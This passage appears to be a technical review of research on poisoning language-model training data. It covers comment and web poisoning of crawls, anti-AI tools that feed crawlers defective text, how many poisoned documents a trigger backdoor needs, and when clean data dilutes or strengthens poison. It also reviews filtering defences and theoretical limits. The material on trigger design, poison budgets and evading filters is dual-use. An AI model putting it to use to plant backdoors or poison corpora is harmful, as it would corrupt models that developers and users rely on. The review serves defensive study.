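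The example uses 250 because Souly and colleagues installed a backdoor with that many poisoned documents, and Graf and colleagues cite the result to argue that comment poisoning is feasible. But the result doesn't show that 250 comments would be enough, because the documents in the backdoor experiment averaged 1,680 tokens and a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens. The comments would contain only about 3% as much poisoned text, and neither group tested whether that amount would work.

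The 0.13% estimate also leaves out obstacles that could stop a real attacker. The sampled pages were already in the crawl, so the estimate doesn't account for whether a crawler would return after the attacker posts a comment and before a moderator deletes it. The researchers tested posting only on their own local copies of blog software, set to allow anonymous comments, and did not test the spam protection on real sites.

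Many comment sections also require an account. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment features, about 23%, let people post without one. The totals don't match those of the main sample, so the two counts are hard to combine. If the same share applied to the main sample, an attacker without accounts would need more than 800,000 random pages instead of 190,000. A real attacker would not choose pages at random, though, and could do better by concentrating on sites that developers tend to keep.

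Graf and colleagues also compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, and conclude that comments could affect more data than all of Wikipedia. Affecting that much data would require commenting on every page that accepts comments. In the collection behind Olmo 3, 3.4% amounts to about 8.6 billion documents, though many are repeated captures of the same page. Like the 6.5% for Wikipedia edits, the figure is a success rate per attempt and does not give one attacker's poison budget.

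### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements doesn't work as a way to plant text in Common Crawl, although anyone who pays an ad network can appear on thousands of sites without each owner's approval. They examined more than a million ad slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because a visitor's browser fetches the advertisement only when the page opens, and Common Crawl stores the page before that happens.

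Some crawlers open pages in a browser, so the researchers fetched 10,000 pages that way. Most ad slots now filled, but 76% of them held a frame from another site, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. About 6% contained readable text, but all of it was suggested links from Google or stray code, and none came from an advertiser. The study covered only automated advertising, not sponsored articles, which a site's owner approves and publishes like other articles.

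Planted text may also have to survive rewriting, because some developers have a language model put web pages into cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this with four kinds of poison, each on more than 250 pages that had already passed the filters. They split the pages into paragraphs and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each one.

Garbled text meant to teach a model to produce nonsense survived in 1.2% of documents, and text that repeated a question word for word survived in 1.0%. In examples meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3% of documents.

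Rewriting therefore protects much better against backdoors triggered by an odd string than against propaganda, which a faithful paraphrase preserves. It helps only if the developer discards the original pages. The test covered only one rewriting model with one instruction.

### What deployed tools have got into public corpora

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for planted material that people had already put online, following the output of tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers. (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, who assumed the 0.1% budget, are a different team.)

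One of these tools, Poison Fountain, is a service that generates text and code with deliberate errors, which website operators can serve to crawlers. According to Futurism, a source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. The other tools were tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. When the researchers crawled a local copy of a tarpit called Iocaine, they still had 5,053 addresses left to visit after 1,500 requests, while a comparable ordinary site had none left after 395.

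The researchers used Reddit posts to identify eight public addresses where people said they were serving such output. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored tool output from only three of them, totaling 564 distinct documents: 495 from a tarpit called Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit, and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' own developers ran all three addresses, and the one independent Poison Fountain site on the list had no record in Common Crawl. The archive also held 4,353 documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, but the researchers didn't count them because no post in their data had disclosed those sites.

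The 104 web archive releases behind Olmo 3 averaged about 2.4 billion documents each. If the six releases from early 2026 were of similar size, the 564 documents would be about one in 26 million. The true number of such documents is probably higher, since the search covered only addresses that people had announced.

The researchers searched two of the crawls in FineWeb, with more than 443 million documents between them, for tarpit pages that had got past a developer's filters. Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in those two crawls, and one of them was in FineWeb, with a timestamp that matched the capture to the second. When the researchers ran archived Nepenthes pages through their own copy of FineWeb's pipeline, 3.0% survived. At that rate, about one of the 36 captured pages would be expected to survive. A single page is weak evidence, but it suggests that such simulations are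 roughly right.

### Why the filters miss errors

The filters mostly check whether a document looks like good text or code, and seldom whether it is correct. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and checked a sample by hand. Of the 164 code documents they checked, 66.5% had at least one defect, such as broken logic or a call to a function that doesn't exist. When they put all the collected code through the filters for StarCoder2, an open code model, 93.6% survived, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. Among the checked documents that survived, 65.2% were defective, so filtering barely changed the share. The comparison assumes that somebody would upload the poisoned code to a repository, because StarCoder2's developers took their code from repositories.

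The filters for C4, an older web corpus, kept 50.8% of Poison Fountain's prose, FineWeb's kept 13.0%, and those for the main DataComp-LM corpus kept 0.1%. The stricter pipelines did not detect the errors in the prose. A single formatting rule accounted for 97% of the removals, and it removed genuine technical documentation even more often. Format also determined which tarpit pages survived. FineWeb's filters kept 69% of the blogger's pages but at most 7% of those the researchers generated with Nepenthes and Iocaine.

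The researchers also tested three published sets of poisoned samples that are known to change a model's behaviour, comparing each with a clean version of the same documents. Across the pipelines, the survival rate of the poisoned samples ranged from 5.9 percentage points below that of the clean versions to 6.4 points above it. These attacks targeted a review classifier, a code-completion model and preference training, so a developer would not normally expect web filters to catch them. Still, the small differences suggest that quality filtering does little to remove poison selectively.

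### Presence in a corpus and effect on a model

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues trained no models, so their findings don't show that any model learned anything from these tools. The captured documents may have had little effect, because Poison Fountain generates a new response to every request, and each defect that the researchers confirmed by hand appeared only once in the 2,000 responses. A backdoor depends on repetition, since the trigger and the unwanted behaviour must appear together often enough in training for the model to learn the connection. Errors that never recur are more likely to make a model slightly worse in general, and such an indiscriminate attack would normally need far more than 14 documents.

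The Nepenthes page in FineWeb is also evidence that planted text can enter a released corpus, but one incoherent page among hundreds of millions is very unlikely to have changed a model. Graf and colleagues trained models on comment-like poison, but they chose the amount themselves instead of deriving it from the 0.13%. An end-to-end test would have to use the amount and kind of text that survived collection.

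### Filtering by source, history and pattern

If filters can't easily recognise poison by its wording, developers can check where the text came from. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that carry out tasks, recommends preferring trusted sources, giving anonymous web text less weight and screening for poison. It also acknowledges that small poison budgets make filtering harder.

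Graf and colleagues suggest several measures against planted comments. Developers could remove comments during extraction, but the model would also lose much ordinary conversation. They could also filter comments separately from the article above them, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Website operators could require accounts, limit how fast people can post, or use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. WordPress, a popular publishing system, appears on about 85% of the pages with comment features, so better protection there would address much of the problem.

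Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing snapshots of the same page from different crawls and treating pages with new user-written text as riskier. Honest people also post comments between crawls, so this comparison would flag almost every active discussion. It is therefore better suited to choosing pages for closer inspection than to deleting them automatically. It also requires developers to keep older versions, whereas the Olmo 3 pipeline keeps only the most recent of a group of near-identical pages, which is the one most likely to contain a newly planted comment. Graf and colleagues didn't test any of these defences.

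Public announcements can also help trace where text came from. A model developer who excluded every address disclosed on Reddit would have removed all 564 documents in the main count but missed the 4,353 from Iocaine's developer. Such a list would help little against an attacker who doesn't disclose their addresses.

Checking the content directly is harder. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues asked six language models to find the defects that human annotators had found in Poison Fountain's output. The best model's agreement with the human labels was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.92. A simpler check for invented names in code wrongly flagged 61.5% of genuine names.

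Filters can also look for patterns across many samples. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter for captioned images. It looks for groups of examples that share an unusual phrase, or whose images resemble one set of examples while their captions resemble another. In tests on 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned samples and 5.4% of the clean ones. Losing that much clean data may be tolerable, given that Olmo 3's developers left out two thirds of the web documents that had survived filtering and deduplication.

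The filter's performance at low poisoning rates is a bigger concern. When Li and colleagues varied the rate for one attack, the filter missed the poison at all four rates they tested below 5%, and data-poisoning attackers usually work at rates well below that. The filter also removed between 5% and 20% of datasets that contained no poison. Against one attack, it removed 91% of the poisoned samples, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time.

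### Private pipelines

All the survival rates above come from open pipelines, which treated Poison Fountain's prose so differently from one another that they are a poor guide to private pipelines. Commercial crawlers may also visit different pages, return more often, or open pages in a browser. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues relied on Common Crawl because the operators of commercial crawlers don't publish what they fetch or store.

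The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a collection of 245 billion raw pages from outside data providers and a selected part of Common Crawl. Removing exact copies left 97 billion. The developers then used different filters for different subjects, so a planted page's chance of surviving would depend on its topic as well as its quality. The page counts indicate the scale of filtering, but they don't give the odds that a planted comment survives, and the providers' crawls may cover pages that Common Crawl does not.

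An attacker also can't test a text against secret filters before posting it, though the failed attempts to improve the comments suggest that access to the filters may not help much. The inclusion probability for a private model could be well above or below 0.13%. The model's developer could estimate it by repeating the simulation with its own crawler and filters, without posting anything on a real site.

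## Whether the budget is a percentage or a number of samples

The budget for a simple backdoor is better measured as a number of samples than as a percentage, and that number can be small. Souly and colleagues planted one with 250 documents, whether the model trained on 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. A percentage is the better measure for an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. For an attacker who wants to change what a model says about one subject, the relevant percentage may be the share of only the training data on that subject.

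### Why percentages mislead

For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a budget of 0.1% is 15 billion tokens, or about nine million documents of 1,680 tokens, like those of Souly and colleagues. For a small research model trained on 12 billion tokens, it is only about 7,000 documents. Assuming 0.1% at every model size therefore means assuming that the attacker produces far more poisoned text as models grow, and there is no obvious reason why a web author would.

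Assuming that the budget is a percentage can also make large models look safer than they are. If an attack really needed 0.1% of the data, almost no one would be able to poison enough samples as training sets grew.

Image researchers met a version of this problem earlier. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) reran published attacks on image classifiers under common conditions and concluded that the poisoned percentage "is not a useful metric for comparisons". They kept it at 1% while varying the size of the training set, so the number of poisoned images varied too. Success rates changed considerably, with no consistent trend, and for two of the attacks, which one looked stronger depended on the size of the dataset.

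This doesn't show that a count would have been better. At a constant 1%, a larger training set contains more poisoned images, so if the count alone decided the outcome, success rates should have risen with the size of the set, but they didn't do so consistently. Most of the attacks also relied on small, carefully calculated changes to images, unlike the language-model backdoors discussed below. The results show only that a percentage means little unless the size of the dataset is given with it.

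### 250 documents and four sizes of model

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called "Chinchilla-optimal" after the study that recommended it as the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they ran each setup with three random seeds.

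The researchers used a backdoor that Zhang, Rando and colleagues had introduced, which makes the model produce gibberish when its input contains the trigger and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour largely because they could measure it in a model immediately after pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests, for instance, is hard to detect at that stage, because a model that has not yet learned to refuse will continue a harmful text anyway.

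They measured success by perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of T tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

where p is the probability the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Ordinary prose scores low and gibberish scores high. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the two scores. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was by then noticeably degraded.

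The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500. In the successful attacks, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The threshold therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents, though the researchers tested no numbers in between.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
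|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

For the largest model, an attacker who followed the 0.1% assumption would have prepared about 620 times as many documents as the successful attack used. Models of different sizes that had seen the same number of poisoned documents were at about the same stage of learning the backdoor, even though the larger ones had seen far more clean text by then. Their progress matched most closely in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

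The larger models also had more training data, so model size and data volume changed together. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the diluting effect of extra clean text. A constant number of documents might then be the result of two opposing effects that happened to balance. The runs on half and double the data varied the amount of clean data while keeping model size fixed, and the change had little effect. But these runs cover only a fourfold range and only the two smaller models. The experiments leave open whether 250 documents would still be enough for a small model trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter.

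### A second backdoor, and how the poison is spread

To check that the result wasn't specific to gibberish, the same team tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They took a published intermediate version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its training from about the halfway point. In each poisoned sample, the text switched from English to German after the trigger.

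Here the researchers measured how often the model changed language in tests with the trigger. To check precision, they also measured how often it stayed in English without the trigger and with a similar but different phrase. They trained for 300 steps of 1,024 samples each, with between 0.1% and 5% of the samples poisoned, or roughly 300 to 15,000 in all. When they plotted success against the number of poisoned samples used in training so far, the curves for the different rates largely overlapped. A model trained at a low rate learned the backdoor later, but after about the same number of poisoned samples.

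The researchers varied how often a poisoned batch came up (every step, every second step or every fifth) and what share of that batch they poisoned (10%, 25% or 50%). Poisoning a larger share of each batch raised the number of poisoned samples needed, but changing the frequency hardly affected it.

They hypothesize that a model needs both a certain amount of poisoned data and a certain number of successive updates on it. Each batch updates the parameters once, so a hundred poisoned samples produce one update if they are all in the same batch, but a hundred updates if they are in separate batches, each building on what the model has already learned. This would explain why a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough in the main experiments. Documents scattered thinly through a huge corpus mostly land in separate batches, so the number of poisoned documents nearly equals the number of updates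 on poisoned data.

This is still a hypothesis, which Souly and colleagues leave for further study. They add that the effect of packing appears only when batches contain many poisoned samples, which they don't expect in a realistic attack.

The amount of clean data a model saw before the poison seemed to matter little. The team took versions of Pythia from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps into its original training and trained each on 10 batches made up entirely of poisoned samples. With the size of the updates held constant, after four batches all three had learned the backdoor well. Four batches are about 4,000 samples, many more than 250, but packing poisoned samples together is the least efficient way to use them. The number of samples needed evidently depends on the attack and how the poison is delivered, even where it doesn't depend on the size of the corpus.

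Clean data that comes afterwards matters more. When the researchers stopped the poison and continued with at least 1,700 steps of clean training, the German backdoor slowly faded. How fast it faded depended on how they had spread the poison earlier, but the pattern was not simple. One model lost the backdoor faster than another at first but kept more of it after 3,000 steps. The researchers had only three such comparisons and did not draw a rule from them. In another run, a model that had seen five poisoned batches near the end of its training lost the backdoor roughly logarithmically, quickly at first and then more slowly. The same clean training also stopped the model from reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder for a tester to find by accident.

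In the runs with gibberish, the poison was spread across all of training, so the model kept training on it until the end. If an attacker's documents all came early, their effect could fade during the rest of training.

### Fine-tuning with 1,000 to 100,000 clean samples

Souly and colleagues then repeated the comparison in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The training set contained poisoned samples (a harmful request with the trigger, followed by a harmful answer), an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger that the model should refuse, and a varying amount of harmless material. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed the number of poisoned samples the attack needed. The attack needed more poisoned samples on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model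 fine-tuned through the company's public interface, but that number also barely changed with the amount of clean data.

The design makes the test a little easier for the attacker than it looks. The extra clean data was harmless material, while the number of refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples. So half of the examples involving harmful requests were poisoned in every run, whatever the poison's share of the whole dataset. The experiment shows that unrelated data doesn't dilute this backdoor, but it didn't test what would happen if the developer added ten or a hundred times as many refusals.

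A second test on GPT-3.5-turbo avoids the problem. It used the German backdoor, and all the clean data were general questions with English answers, the same kind of task as the poisoned samples. With 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training samples, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned samples to exceed an 80% success rate. That is 5–9% of the smallest set and 0.05–0.09% of the largest. This is probably the cleanest evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their percentage in fine-tuning, although the researchers ran most settings on the largest dataset only once because of the cost.

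They also looked for formulas that fit the results. For Llama, with n training samples of which β are poisoned, the search produced

$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

in which the size of the dataset matters very little. According to the formula, an attacker who wants a 50% success rate needs about 17 poisoned samples among 1,000 and about 20 among 100,000. The number required grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which for practical purposes is hardly growth at all. For the Pythia runs, the best formula didn't contain n.

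The useful finding is the weak dependence on n, and the constants shouldn't be taken too seriously. Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas would fit equally well within the range they tested. Their formula for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo predicts an 80% success rate at 32 to 37 poisoned samples, but the actual runs needed 50 to 90.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also had a large effect. On GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest value. The developer usually sets the learning rate, so an attacker can't know in advance whether the attack will need closer to 20 samples or 90.

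The other was the poison's position in the training data. Poison worked best when the researchers shuffled it through the data. Placed at the end, it worked with 100 samples or more but not with 20, and it had little effect if the learning rate shrank towards zero during training, as it often does. The paper is inconsistent about poison at the beginning. According to the text, 20 samples were sufficient there, but according to a figure caption, early poison was mostly ineffective. The two descriptions may refer to different amounts of clean data afterwards, since training on 100,000 further clean samples brought the success rate close to zero.

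A different group (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) has since reported the same pattern with a more complex behaviour in *SilentCall*. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, the number of poisoned samples predicted whether the attack succeeded, but their share of the data did not. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned samples succeeded.

### Why clean data might not dilute a backdoor

Clean data counteracts many kinds of poison, but it weakens a backdoor only through the slow fading already described. Clean samples don't contain the trigger, so they don't train the model to ignore it.

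Clean samples can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on a fixed set of poisoned samples mixed with increasing numbers of clean ones of the same kind. In one experiment, the poison was 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model that the researchers had told to answer only in German. Each request for a list contained a particular name, the trigger, and the lists themselves contained no German. Other researchers had shown that a model can pick up such a trait from another model's unrelated output if both started from the same parameters. A model trained on the poisoned lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, whose requests contained another name or no name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger appeared, and never in the control tests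 without it.

The extra training steps don't explain this. Training on the poison alone for just as long had no effect, and twenty times as much poison without clean data produced German in at most 4% of answers. When the team fixed the total at 30,000 samples and varied the poisoned share, success peaked at 59% with 30% poison and was zero at both 0% and 100%.

Clarke and colleagues explain this by the contrast between poisoned and clean samples. The task and the trigger always appear together in the poisoned samples, so those samples alone don't show which of the two goes with the unusual behaviour. Training favours simple solutions, and in their regression model the simple solution attributes the behaviour mostly to the task. Clean samples contain the same task without the trigger, which rules out that solution, so the model connects the behaviour with the trigger instead.

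The effect seen with number lists also appeared in an image classifier. When the classifier was trained on 500 mislabelled digits that carried a white patch, the patch made it misread other digits 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised that to 60.5%. In the language experiments, however, unrelated clean data weakened the backdoor somewhat. The attack also needed a minimum number of poisoned samples, however much clean data the researchers added.

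These experiments are a direct counterexample to the idea that adding clean data must weaken a backdoor. They also show that a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless. But they use far higher shares of poison than a web author could expect to achieve, and they mostly test traits that the poisoned samples don't openly display, so they don't show that a larger pretraining corpus would strengthen an ordinary backdoor.

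There is also a mathematical account, for a much simpler model. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a classifier with one adjustable nonlinear feature. The attacker poisons a fraction π of one class and adds a trigger of strength α, meaning how far it moves an input away from ordinary ones. If the model can only weigh features it already has, success depends on πα². If it can learn a new feature from the data, as modern networks do, that feature can line up with the trigger, and success depends on πα⁴. The strength needed for a given success rate is therefore

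$$\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/2}\ \text{(fixed features)},\qquad \alpha\propto\pi^{-1/4}\ \text{(learned features)}$$

If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong for the first model but only about three times as strong for the second. Experiments with small networks on standard image sets showed the same ordering.

Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant count in language models. It is consistent with that finding but doesn't quite predict it. If the corpus grows a hundredfold and the number of poisoned samples stays the same, π falls a hundredfold, and the trigger in their model still has to become three times as strong. The analysis explains why dilution might hurt an attacker less than older theory suggested, but not why it would hardly hurt at all. It also assumes unlimited data and uses only fractions, so the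 number of poisoned samples never appears in the formulas.

### What 250 documents have not been shown to do

The figure of 250 documents is often cited more broadly than the experiment behind it supports. The backdoor in that experiment makes a model produce nonsense, which is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could choose. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is nearly 60 times as large, and 250 documents would be about 0.000003% of it. There is some reason to expect the count to hold at that scale, since it held across corpora that differed in size by a factor of more than 40, but nobody has published a test. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises both limits, and concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible without proving that 250 documents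 could plant a complex behaviour in a leading commercial model.

Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not put their gibberish models through realistic post-training. Later citations sometimes omit this limitation. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites the study as evidence that pretraining poison survives fine-tuning and preference training, but Souly and colleagues ran tests of this kind only on other backdoors, and the results mostly suggested the opposite.

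The same later paper gives a first indication of how much poison a harder behaviour might need. Its backdoor makes a model that carries out tasks by typing commands run a command of the attacker's choosing. The researchers pretrained a model with 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then gave it full, clean post-training. They counted a test as a success if the model issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned and a rare string as the trigger, one run succeeded on 20% of test prompts. With 0.01% the figure was 0.8%, and with 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%.

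The 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the successful gibberish attack. A similar amount of poisoned text, spread over ten times as many documents, therefore had almost no effect. The comparison isn't fair, because one study measured a simple behaviour at the end of pretraining and the other a complicated one after several more stages. The difference could come from the behaviour, the post-training or both. Each of the lower rates was also tested in only one run, which is probably why the smallest budget did slightly better than the next one up.

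The low result doesn't contradict the claim that the count matters more than the share. The researchers lowered the rate while keeping the corpus size fixed, so count and share fell together and the runs can't separate their effects. The runs do suggest that if a constant number of documents is enough, that number can be very different for different behaviours. Settling the point would require holding the number of these documents fixed while varying the size of the corpus, ideally measuring the effect both before and after post-training.

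### General damage still depends on the share

An indiscriminate attack has no trigger to distinguish poisoned samples from clean ones. Each poisoned sample competes with all the clean ones, so a few hundred documents are unlikely to make a large model noticeably worse at everything.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage. They trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the data was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. For a poisoning rate ε, the relative increase followed an approximate power law:

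$$\frac{\text{perplexity}_{\text{poisoned}}}{\text{perplexity}_{\text{clean}}}-1\;\approx\;C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The damage shrinks smoothly as the rate falls, with no threshold like the one between 100 and 250 documents. C and a both changed with the size of the model and the length of training, so the damage doesn't depend on the rate alone. But if an attacker keeps the number of corrupted samples fixed while the corpus grows, ε falls, and the law implies less and less damage unless changes in C and a make up for it.

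A simple argument suggests that damage should fall steeply as the amount of poison decreases. Near the best setting of a model's parameters, a small amount of poison shifts them by a distance proportional to ε. But the loss on clean data is flat at its lowest point, so this shift raises it only in proportion to ε². A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds for smooth models under standard conditions, but find that real language models don't follow it and have an exponent that isn't a whole number. They attribute the difference to rare examples that carry much of the useful information in text, although for actual language models they offer this as a hypothesis.

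They used higher poisoning rates than studies of backdoors do, because lower ones would have made little difference to general quality.

### The data on one subject

Between a backdoor and general damage lies the attacker who wants to change what a model produces on one subject, for everyone and without a trigger. Clean data on that subject does compete with the poison, while data on other subjects may hardly matter. A more informative measure would then be

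$$\frac{m}{n_s+m}$$

where m is the number of poisoned samples and n_s the number of clean samples on the same subject. For a subject that few people write about, this share can be large even if the poison is a vanishing part of the whole corpus. A backdoor with an invented trigger is the extreme case. No clean sample mentions the trigger, so n_s is zero and the poison makes up everything the model ever learns about it, whatever the size of the corpus. That may be part of the reason why a fixed number of documents works, though no one seems to have tested it by using triggers that are common in ordinary text.

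Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *Nightshade*, an attack on image generators. The attacker alters images so that they look normal to a person but teach the model the wrong picture for one word in its prompts. Fewer than 100 altered images corrupted a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used generator trained on hundreds of millions of images. Their explanation is that even a huge collection contains relatively few images for any one concept.

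The comparison with hundreds of millions is somewhat misleading, because in the tests on that model the victim started from the finished generator and trained it further on about 100,000 images. A hundred altered images are 0.1% of those, and a much larger share of the ones that showed the targeted concept. The result is good evidence that a small number of altered images can spoil one concept when a developer updates a model, but weaker evidence that the same hundred would matter in the original collection, where far more clean images of the concept would dilute them.

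In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced part of the Pile with articles containing medical misinformation, trained language models on the result and had people judge the models' answers. In one experiment, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with about 2,000 false articles on vaccines. Harmful content in the answers rose by 4.8%, but the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests.

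The 0.001% is a share of all the text, most of which has nothing to do with vaccines. If one token in 10,000 of the clean corpus concerned vaccines, that would be 10 million tokens, and the million false ones would make up about 9% of what the model read on the subject. The true share depends on how much the Pile contains about vaccines, but it must be far higher than 0.001%. The poisoned model gave harmful answers more often, but it did not reliably repeat the misinformation. The researchers put the articles straight into the training set, so the experiment does not test whether pages published on the web would get through crawling and filtering.

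Graf and colleagues have since measured a similar effect with poison written like public comments. The comments favoured one of two rival names, and the researchers tested which name the model preferred. In their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the favoured name won 55.3% of the time without poison. Poisoning 0.001% of tokens raised this by 3.0 percentage points, 0.01% by 9.5 and 0.1% by 18.6. Before any fine-tuning, the shift was roughly stable across model sizes, particularly at the higher rates. It grew steadily with the amount of poison, so an attacker with a small budget still gets a weaker bias, whereas the gibberish backdoor had no effect with 100 documents.

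## How many poisoned samples a learner can tolerate

The 250-document backdoor worked against ordinary training, which has no defence against poison. A learner designed to resist poison could tolerate more of it, and theorists have worked out some limits on how much more. The limit depends on the poisoned share of the data if the goal is average accuracy, and on how much clean data a learner needs to get a particular input right if the goal is to protect that input.

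### A floor under the average error

In 1984 Leslie Valiant introduced what became the standard mathematical model of learning from examples, and he later proposed a version with malicious errors. Each time the learner asks for a sample, it gets a correctly labelled one, drawn from the real data, with probability 1 − η. With probability η, an adversary supplies whatever it likes. Kearns and Li, who analysed this model in 1993, gave the adversary unlimited computing power and full knowledge of everything the learner had done so far. Against such an adversary, no learner can guarantee an error below

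$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

To see why, suppose two candidate rules agree on everything except one kind of input, which makes up a share ε of the real data. Correctly labelled samples of that kind reach the learner at a rate of (1 − η)ε. The adversary spends all its turns sending the same inputs with the opposite label, at a rate of η. If the two rates are equal, then

$$(1-\eta)\,\varepsilon=\eta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

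and the learner sees both labels equally often whichever rule is true. More data doesn't help. If the learner picks the wrong rule, it misclassifies every input of that kind, which is a share ε of the total. A learner that answered at random on those inputs could halve its expected error, but not remove it.

The floor equals the ratio of poisoned to clean samples. If the adversary controls 1% of the samples, the floor is 0.01/0.99, or about 1.01%.

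The bound applies when a learner's guarantee must hold for every possible distribution of the data, including the one that suits the adversary best, so a learner may do better on a real dataset. But many learners do worse. The best efficient algorithms known for some simple classifiers tolerate far less malicious noise than the bound allows. When Koh and colleagues added 3% poison to a spam filter's training data, its error rose by 21 percentage points, seven times the minimum the bound implies for that ratio.

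Accidental errors are much less harmful than deliberate ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) reviews earlier results showing that many learning algorithms can still reach any desired accuracy with enough data if every label has the same chance of being wrong and that chance is below one half. This is possible because the correct labels eventually outnumber the wrong ones in every part of the input space. An adversary can prevent this by concentrating its samples where they match or outnumber the correct ones.

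Because of this concentration, a small average error can still matter. If one family of malicious programs makes up 1% of the files a virus scanner checks, a poisoned scanner could pass every program in that family and still be right about 99% of files. The same error rate spread evenly over all files would be a nuisance, but it would help the attacker very little.

### Why small indiscriminate attacks have been weak

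Indiscriminate attacks that poison a few percent of the training data have often done little damage to neural networks. In *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) asked whether this was due to poor attack methods or a real limit on what such attacks can do.

They start with a bad model that the attacker would like the victim to end up with, described by its parameters w. Training settles on a model only if the average gradient there is zero, since otherwise the next step would move the parameters. The clean data pulls the parameters away from w, so the poisoned samples have to cancel that pull:

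$$g_{\text{clean}}(w)+\varepsilon_d\,g_{\text{poison}}(w)=0$$

Here g is the average gradient over the clean or the poisoned samples, and ε_d is the ratio of poisoned to clean samples. The fewer poisoned samples there are, the larger their average gradient must be.

For common classifiers, there is a limit to how hard a sample can pull in the required direction. A sample that supports the bad model has less and less effect as the model fits it better. In logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, the limit works out at about 0.28, which gives a minimum ratio of

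$$\tau=\frac{\langle w,\,g_{\text{clean}}(w)\rangle}{0.28}\approx 3.6\,\langle w,\,g_{\text{clean}}(w)\rangle$$

where the angle brackets measure how far the clean gradient points along w. Below τ, no set of poisoned samples can produce that model, however cleverly the attacker designs them.

Least-squares regression, which predicts a number, has no such limit. Its gradient grows with the size of the error, so a single sample with an extreme enough value can influence the model as much as the attacker wants. This assumes that the victim accepts such values. A check that rejects impossible house prices, for example, would restore a limit.

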